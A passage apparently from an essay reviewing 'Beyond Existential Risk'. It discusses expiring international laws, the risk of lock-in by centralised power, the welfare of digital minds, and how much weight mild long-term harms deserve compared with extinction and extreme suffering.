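*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws should expire unless governments reauthorize them, and that there should be a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. A law that came up for renewal every 50 years would face 20,000 votes in a million years. Even if each vote had only a one in a thousand chance of ending a rule that made life dull, the rule would last 50,000 years on average, or 5% of the million years.

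Keeping options open can have drawbacks. Hanson points out that MacAskill would like civilization to have enough central power to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. A body with that much power might also be able to lock something in.

Renewable laws also protect only those who notice a harm and have a say in the vote. People designed to like their circumstances will vote to renew the laws, and the trillion bored digital workers may have no vote. To help these workers, someone would have to find out how digital minds feel and give their interests some legal weight. But people who worry about extreme suffering in digital minds already have reason to do both. A test sensitive enough to detect mild boredom might take more work, and it would be reasonable to look for agony first.

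Attention to mild harms could do real damage if it drew people away from preventing extinction or extreme suffering. By the figures above, a researcher who left that work to study permanent boredom would do as much good only if they were 120 times as effective at changing its probability. This is a strong argument against building a large field around mild harms, but a much weaker one against considering them in decisions that people have to make anyway. For example, a government designing a permanent institution to prevent bioterrorism could, with little extra effort, ask whether the institution's rules would make everyone's life slightly worse and how later generations could change them.
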